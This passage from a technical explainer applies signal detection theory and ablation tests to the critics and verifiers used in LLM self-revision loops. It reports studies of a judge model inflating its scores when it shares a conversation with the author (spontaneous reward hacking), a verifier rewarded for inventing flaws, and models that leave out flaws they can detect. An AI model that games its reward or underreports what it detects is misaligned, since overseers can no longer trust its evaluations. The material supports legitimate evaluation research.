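Meng and colleagues then paired generators and critics saved after 20, 30 and 45 training steps. Using a later version of either one improved the final pages, whichever version of the other it was paired with. The WebRise score rose from 38.4 with the earliest version of both to 41.5 with the latest. The improvement from later critics is good evidence that the critic contributed. However, the reviser always came from the same training step as the generator, so we can't tell how much of the generator's effect came from better drafts and how much from better revision.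 Separating the two would require varying all three roles independently, in 27 combinations instead of nine.

Revisions can turn out differently even when their critiques score the same. Two critiques of a petition page gave identical verdicts on every requirement and had the same D of 0.75. Both correctly reported that signing was broken, but only one found the error that disabled it. The reviser carried out both critiques' suggestions, and only the suggestion from the critique that found the error fixed the page. In another case, a critique recommended the right repair, but one revision left it out and failed, while another included it and passed. A failed revision can therefore result from a wrong verdict, bad advice or poor execution, and the final page alone doesn't show which.

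### When the critic and author share a conversation

A loop can also change the critic's standards. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used one language model as both judge and author to edit 23 college application essays. The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 and wrote feedback, then the author revised the essay, and they repeated this five times. Three human raters per essay scored the versions with the same rubric but saw only one version at a time.

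With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The judge and human raters agreed on continued improvement only in grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still inflated, but the human scores also rose in the later rounds.

Another copy of GPT-3.5, which scored each essay without seeing the earlier conversation, gave scores close to the human ones. Using a language model as judge, or the same model in both roles, therefore can't by itself explain the inflation. When the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, the judge's scores diverged from the human ratings, and more so with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though 23 essays may have been too few to detect a smaller gap.

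Testing the critic on finished answers may therefore not show how it behaves during the revision loop. A fair test would give it the same conversation history it had when it wrote the comment.

### How to test a single edit

In the earlier example about South Africa's president, the draft names Jacob Zuma, and the critic points out that Zuma has left office and asks for the current president. Suppose the revision names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check recent sources. An investigator can test both edits by running the reviser 50 times on the same draft under each of several conditions, and counting how often each edit appears. The results might look like this:

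| What the reviser receives | Names Ramaphosa | Adds the caveat |
|---|---|---|
| The original critique | 48 | 30 |
| No critique | 2 | 27 |
| An irrelevant critique | 3 | 28 |
| Only the verdict "incorrect" | 20 | 29 |

The caveat comes mainly from the reviser, which adds it about as often without the critique. The difference of three runs could easily be due to chance.

The correction depended on the critique, but the name came from the reviser, because the critic never mentioned Ramaphosa. Given only the verdict, the reviser produced the name 20 times, so it often needed only to know that the draft was wrong. The rest of the critique made the correction more reliable. If the critique had included the name, the investigator could have replaced it with a false one to see whether the reviser copied or corrected it.

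The counts also give a probability that a particular edit depended on the critique. If an edit appears at rate a with the critique and rate b without it, and the critique never prevents an edit that would otherwise have happened, that probability is

$$1 - \frac{b}{a}.$$

This is 96% for the name and 10% for the caveat.

If a critique contains several comments, the investigator should delete each one separately and then all of them together. Two comments might each be enough to cause the same edit, in which case deleting only one would change nothing.

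Asking the reviser why it made an edit is a poor substitute for comparing its answers with and without the criticism. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested whether models could report which of a user's suggestions had influenced their answers. An untrained Qwen3-8B answered "none" for 97–98% of the suggestions that had influenced it. Training raised its accuracy to 86% on a measure where guessing gives 50%, but the training labels came from comparing answers with and without the suggestion.

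A comment can cause an edit even if the critic rarely makes that comment. The investigator can check how common the comment is by running the critic repeatedly on the same draft. If the critic points out in 45 of 50 runs that Zuma has left office, the comment reflects a stable tendency, at least for that draft. If it does so only twice, the edit depended on an unusual comment, which is weak evidence about what the critic generally looks for.

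## What do the flaws a critic reports and misses reveal about its objective?

To learn what a critic looks for in general, an investigator needs drafts with known flaws, so they can tell which flaws the critic reports, which it misses and which it makes up.

Suppose a critic reads the draft that names Jacob Zuma as South Africa's president and reports no errors. It may be unable to detect the error, perhaps because most of its training text predates 2018. In that case, a more capable critic would solve the problem. It may instead detect the error but have learned in training not to mention errors of this kind, which a different training reward would fix. Or it may act as if errors are rare, and so need more evidence than this draft provides before reporting one. A new prompt might be enough to change that.

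### Separating ability from caution

*Signal detection theory* separates how well an observer can detect something from how readily the observer reports it. Applied to a critic, the theory assumes that each answer produces some amount of evidence of a flaw. Flawed answers produce more evidence on average than sound ones, but the two ranges overlap. The critic reports a flaw whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold.

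The *hit rate*, H, is the share of flawed answers in which the critic reports the flaw. The *false-alarm rate*, FA, is the share of sound answers in which it reports a flaw that isn't there. If the evidence is normally distributed, with the same spread for flawed and sound answers, these rates determine the critic's *sensitivity*, d′, and its *criterion*, c:

$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(FA)\big).$$

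The function z is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity is the distance between the average evidence for flawed answers and for sound ones, in standard deviations. The criterion is how far the threshold is above the midpoint between those averages. A positive criterion means the critic reports a flaw only when the evidence is strong, and a negative one means it reports flaws readily.

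| Critic | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Cautious | 50% | 2.3% | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The cautious critic misses half of the flaws but distinguishes flawed answers from sound ones as well as the balanced critic does. In 1,000 answers, 100 of them flawed, the balanced critic would report 84 real flaws and 144 false ones, while the cautious critic would report 50 real flaws and 21 false ones.

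Accuracy alone would be a poor measure of either critic's ability. If half of all answers are flawed, the balanced critic is right 84% of the time and the cautious one 74%. If only a tenth are flawed, the balanced critic's accuracy is still 84%, but the cautious one's rises to 93%.

### What a threshold implies

The criterion also shows how strong the evidence must be before the critic reports a flaw. Let x be the evidence, measured from the midpoint. Dividing the normal density for flawed answers by the density for sound ones gives the *likelihood ratio*:

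$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{flawed})}{p(x \mid \text{sound})} = \frac{e^{-(x-d'/2)^2/2}}{e^{-(x+d'/2)^2/2}} = e^{d'x}.$$

At the threshold, where x = c, the ratio is e^(d′c). For the balanced critic this is 1, so it reports a flaw whenever the evidence is more likely to come from a flawed answer than from a sound one. For the cautious critic it is e², so it reports a flaw only when the evidence is at least about 7.4 times as likely to come from a flawed answer.

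A critic that minimised the expected cost of its mistakes would report a flaw whenever

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{flawed})}{p(x \mid \text{sound})} > \frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{flawed})} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}.$$

We can therefore infer from the cautious critic's reports and omissions that the right side is about 7.4, but not how that number divides into its two factors. It could reflect an assumed flaw rate of 12% with equal weight on the two mistakes, or a rate of 50% with 7.4 times as much weight on a false alarm as on a miss. It could even reflect a rate of 2% with 6.6 times as much weight on a miss as on a false alarm. These are different descriptions of the same behaviour, and the critic needn't represent any of the numbers internally.

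The simple formulas can mislead if the evidence varies more for one group than for the other. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested three small language models on factual questions, using the probability a model gave its own answer as evidence that the answer was correct. This evidence varied more for correct answers than for incorrect ones in all 42 conditions.

Critics may have a similar imbalance. Suppose the evidence has a standard deviation of 1 for sound answers and 2 for flawed ones, and the averages are 2 apart. A threshold with 16% false alarms then gives 69% hits, for a d′ of 1.5. A stricter threshold with 2.3% false alarms gives 50% hits, for a d′ of 2.0. The critic seems to have become more sensitive, although only its threshold moved. Measuring both rates at several thresholds, for example by asking the critic how confident it is, would reveal the imbalance.

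### How training rewards shape reports

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early OpenAI critic for code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They then compared critiques of the altered code, rating whether each caught the bug, whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks, and how helpful it was overall. Their instructions were to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to score highly on that model.

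This reward discouraged both misses and false alarms, with the trade-off between them determined by the contractors' judgments rather than set directly. CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the same code. On naturally occurring bugs, the version trained with reinforcement learning alone could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT, although its claims were more often correct. McAleese and colleagues attribute this partly to the critic being more conservative and partly to it having less training compute. Compared with a version of ChatGPT trained for a similar time, the critic caught more bugs and a larger share of its claims were correct, so training had improved its ability as well as making it more cautious.

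The full system also searches for a better critique. It repeatedly forces the critic to quote another passage of the code and comment on it, keeping the continuations that the reward model scores highest. From 28 sampled critiques, it returns the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward-model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}.$$

Raising λ produces longer critiques that catch more bugs but also contain more nitpicks and invented bugs. With the same trained critic, four settings of λ gave critiques averaging two, three, four and five quoted passages. The critic is itself a generator with a selector, so when the system fails to mention a bug, the generator may have missed it or the selector may have discarded a critique that mentioned it. An investigator would need the logged candidates, including the 27 discarded critiques, to know which happened.

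CriticGPT's contractors could mark a critique down for inventing bugs, but a reward based only on the final verdict doesn't penalise invented flaws. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier to list the problems in a mathematical proof and then give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. If the output had the right format, the reward was 1 minus the distance between the verifier's score and an expert's. Suppose an expert gives a proof 0.5 because it omits a minor case. A verifier that also gives 0.5 gets the full reward, even if it lists an algebra mistake that doesn't exist.

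To prevent this, Shao and colleagues had experts grade the verifier's analyses, then used those grades to train a second verifier to check whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. They multiplied the first verifier's reward by the second one's grade. The average grade of the first verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs were as accurate as before. Hit and false-alarm rates calculated from the scores alone would not have shown this improvement, so an investigator should count a hit only if the critic names the right flaw.

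The second verifier also gave the grades of 0.85 and 0.96, so some of the improvement could come from learning to score well with it rather than from describing flaws more faithfully. Because it checks the problems that an analysis reports, an analysis that names one fatal error and omits another might still get full marks. If a verifier trained this way omitted an error, that would be weak evidence that it hadn't detected the error.

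The mix of training examples can influence a critic as much as the reward does. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) rewarded a verifier for correctly labelling mathematics solutions "True" or "False". When about 75% of the training solutions were wrong, the verifier soon labelled almost everything "False". Training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions solved the problem.

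Signal detection theory suggests that this was close to the best policy for a weak verifier, although Yang and colleagues call it reward hacking. With three wrong solutions for every right one, and both kinds of error equally bad, the best threshold is a likelihood ratio of one third. The table shows what that threshold implies at different levels of sensitivity.

| d′ | Wrong solutions labelled "False" | Right solutions labelled "False" |
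|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 94% | 33% |
| 1.0 | 95% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 97% |

A verifier that is rewarded for accuracy but can barely tell right from wrong does best by nearly always giving the more common label. If most solutions are wrong, it will reject almost all of them, and an investigator might think it had learned to be harsh when the cause was weak ability and unbalanced data. WebLoop's diagnosis reward avoids this problem because it equals the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate (H − FA), so a verifier that always gives the same label scores zero.

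Developers may also choose the threshold on purpose. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a code reviewer that OpenAI trained to put precision before recall. *Precision* is the share of reported flaws that are real, and *recall* is another name for the hit rate. They accepted more misses because developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. They wanted findings with a high value of

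$$P(\text{correct}) \times S - V - P(\text{incorrect}) \times F,$$

where S is the cost that a correct finding saves, V is the cost of checking it and F is the cost of a false alarm. This value is positive only if

$$P(\text{correct}) > \frac{V+F}{S+F}.$$

Suppose V is 1 and F is 4. A bug that would do 10 units of harm is worth reporting if the reviewer is more than 36% sure of it. A typo that would do 1 unit of harm is never worth reporting, even if the reviewer is certain. From the reviewer's silence about typos, we could then infer that they have low value under its objective, but not whether it can detect them.

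OpenAI uses automated checks with the opposite priority when it trains models to write code. Trębacz and colleagues consider over-sensitive checks acceptable there because catching mistakes matters more than avoiding false alarms. Developers can also change the reviewer's balance after training by asking for only the most critical problems or for as many findings as possible, so its reports partly reflect those instructions.

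A GPT-5 model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the whole codebase and could run code. Together, these changes point to higher sensitivity. A critic that sees only the changed lines may miss a bug because the evidence lies elsewhere in the code.

### Detecting a flaw without reporting it

A critic may have information about an answer's quality that it leaves out of its comments. Saunders and colleagues tested this by training the same models both to judge whether an answer had a flaw and to write a critique of it. They generated two answers to each question and chose between them in two ways. One used the model's estimate of whether each answer was flawed. The other picked the answer whose critique raised the less serious valid problem. People judged the critiques of summaries, and software judged those for tasks with checkable answers.

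For summaries and a logic puzzle, choosing answers by the model's estimates worked better than choosing them by its critiques, so the critiques left out some of what the model could detect. For addition and a reading-comprehension test, the critiques worked better. As models became more capable, the gap for summaries stayed about the same, and the other tasks showed no consistent trend.

The comparison isn't perfectly even, because a person or program checked whether each critique was valid, while the estimates had no such outside help. The estimates may also have relied on clues that aren't flaws. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model could recognise an annotator's writing style and use it to predict a poor summary. The model would then be right that the summary has a flaw without being able to identify one.

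A critic may report fewer flaws than it can detect because naming a flaw is harder than judging that one is probably present. The gap does not show that training discouraged the critic from reporting flaws, since these models learned from human examples, with no reinforcement learning to penalise unwelcome comments.

Researchers can also look for the missing information inside the model. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and compared their answers with those of *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. For short chat messages, the probes had a median d′ of 1.35, while the models' answers were mostly near or below zero. A negative d′ means that AI texts gave the model less evidence of AI authorship than human texts did. A more cautious threshold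 can't cause this, because it doesn't change which texts produce more evidence.

Post-training lowered the sensitivity of the answers by 0.34 on average, but raised it for sentences such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes separated true sentences from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models gave poor answers until post-training corrected them. Training can therefore increase or decrease how much of a model's information reaches its answers.

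These were judgments of authorship and truth, not critiques. A successful probe is also limited evidence that the model could have reported what the probe detected. A classifier that used only word frequencies had a d′ of 1.73 on the same chat messages, better than the typical probe, so the useful cues were in the text. The probe may have found them even if the model had not connected them to the question.

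### How context moves the threshold

The same critic can report different flaws in different settings. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five language models review restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements. The models could always see the customer reviews that revealed the error. The researchers changed only the account of how the assistant reached its recommendation, from none to a detailed one that claimed to have checked the broken requirement.

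| Account shown to the reviewing model | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Most detailed | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Given a confident account, the models still caught nearly every error but rejected many more good recommendations. The change was largest for a Qwen model, whose false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%, and much smaller for two Claude models. Because the hit rates were so close to 100%, the values of d′ are imprecise, and the experiment can't show whether a detailed account would hide a subtler error.

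In about 60% of the false alarms, the model complained that it couldn't tell which restaurant a customer review described. When Chen and colleagues labelled each review with its restaurant, this complaint disappeared and false alarms fell sharply. More detailed accounts still raised the false-alarm rates of the three non-Claude models. A developer who saw only the rejections, without the models' stated reasons, might have blamed the critic's training for a fault in how the pipeline displayed its evidence.

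An earlier exchange can instead make a critic more lenient. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, had three models check step-by-step mathematics solutions. In some runs, the conversation already contained a completed check and repair of a different problem. The earlier check and repair lowered the false-alarm rate by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points across all 15 combinations of model and prompt wording, compared with an unrelated exchange of the same length.

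The criterion moved towards leniency in all 15 combinations, and 13 of these changes remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but none of the changes in d′ did. Sensitivity may still have changed, because the estimate of d′ had twice the standard error of the criterion estimate and most of the changes in d′ were slightly positive. The finding also doesn't apply to every model. The researchers excluded two Gemma models whose false-alarm rates didn't change when they were told to be lenient or strict, and the earlier exchange slightly raised the rate for one of them.

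A critic in a revision loop often works after such an exchange, so it may let more flaws pass in later rounds even if its training and ability haven't changed. Pan and colleagues' essay judge may be another example, since it gave inflated scores when it shared a conversation with the author.

Arguments about an answer can also change a judge's verdict. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that reading only the defence by the answer's author mainly made the judge more willing to accept the answer, whether or not it was correct. Adding an independent critic gave the judge better evidence. In three of five pairings of models, the judge's acceptance of wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 points with the critic, and its rejection of correct ones changed little.

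Even changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's outputs are, may affect more than the threshold. In Cacioli's experiment, raising the temperature changed both the threshold and how well the evidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones, partly because the models gave different answers. A fair test therefore needs to use the deployed critic's prompt, sampling settings and conversation history.

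### Testing a critic with planted flaws

An investigator can separate the possible reasons for a miss by planting flaws of known kinds, severities and frequencies. For answers about heads of government, the flaws might include a wrong name, a wrong date and a missing caveat, each in minor and serious versions. The investigator should also rewrite the sound answers by the same process, without adding flaws, so that the critic can't identify the flawed ones by the rewriter's style.

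The investigator would first run the critic as usual and calculate both rates for each kind of flaw. The false-alarm rate for wrong dates, for example, is the share of sound answers in which the critic reports a wrong date. With 500 flawed and 500 sound answers, the standard errors for the cautious critic would be about 0.14 for d′ and 0.07 for c.

A critic's ordinary reports can't show whether it is able to detect a flaw it rarely mentions. Suppose the critic's true d′ for that flaw is 2 but its criterion is 3. It reports only 2.3% of these flaws and has almost no false alarms. From 100 flawed and 100 sound answers, an investigator might see two hits and no false alarms. The usual correction for zero counts would give a d′ of about 0.6, so the investigator could mistake the critic's caution for a poor ability to detect the flaw.

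A *forced choice* avoids this problem. The investigator shows the critic the flawed and sound versions of an answer together and asks which one has the flaw. The critic has to choose one, so its general reluctance to report flaws has no effect. Under the same assumptions as before, the share of correct choices is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution. A critic with a d′ of 2 should choose correctly 92% of the time, whether it is balanced, cautious or almost silent.

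The investigator can then repeat the ordinary test with different instructions, such as telling the critic that half of the answers are flawed or asking it to report every flaw, however small.

| Reason for the misses | Forced choice | Told that half of the answers are flawed | Asked to report every flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| The critic can't detect the flaw. | About 50% correct | Any extra hits come with just as many extra false alarms. | The same |
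| It has learned not to mention this kind of flaw. | Well above 50% | It reports more flaws of other kinds but few of this kind. | It may report this kind, unless the training overrides the instruction. |
| It acts as if flaws are rare. | Well above 50% | It reports more flaws of every kind. | It reports more flaws of every kind. |

A critic that does well in the forced choice can recognize the flaw. Doing poorly is weaker evidence that it can't, because training that discourages the critic from reporting a flaw could also affect its choice.

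Changing the stated frequency of flaws can help separate the two factors in the threshold. Raising the frequency from 10% to 50% reduces the odds against a flaw from 9:1 to 1:1. If a critic minimised expected loss and used the stated frequency as its prior, its likelihood-ratio threshold would also fall by a factor of nine. A threshold of 7.4 at the lower frequency would fall to about 0.8, which implies that the critic gives a false alarm slightly less weight than a miss.

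Real models don't adjust to new odds by exactly the right amount. When Laubrock told models that 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI, the base models changed their judgments less than the new odds justified, and most post-trained models changed theirs more. The calculation therefore gives only a rough estimate of the costs. Comparing estimates across kinds of flaw is safer, because an overreaction that affects every kind equally cancels out.

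Comparing how often a critic reports minor and serious flaws can reveal more about its objective. Suppose a critic has a d′ of 2 in the forced choice for both typos and wrong names, but reports 84% of the wrong names and only 5% of the typos. Its criterion is 0 for the names and 2.6 for the typos, so its likelihood-ratio threshold is 1 for the names and about 200 for the typos. If both flaws are equally common in the test and the critic has been told so, the difference suggests that its training penalized comments about typos, as the formula for OpenAI's reviewer would. It could also come from training data in which annotators seldom mentioned typos.

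Planted flaws may not resemble natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found that planted bugs were more severe on average than natural bugs and harder for people to catch. Mohsin and colleagues' verifier rejected more of the planted flaws than of the natural ones. The test should therefore include some natural flaws. Flaws that people have found aren't a fair sample either, because they leave out the ones that everyone missed.

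Answers labeled sound also need checking, because the critic may report a real flaw that the labels missed. Mazaheri and Mazaheri examined 50 apparent false alarms by hand. The critic was wrong in 41, applied a stricter but defensible standard in eight, and was probably right in one where the label was mistaken. The eight stricter judgments are useful evidence about the critic's standards, even though they count as mistakes in the false-alarm rate.
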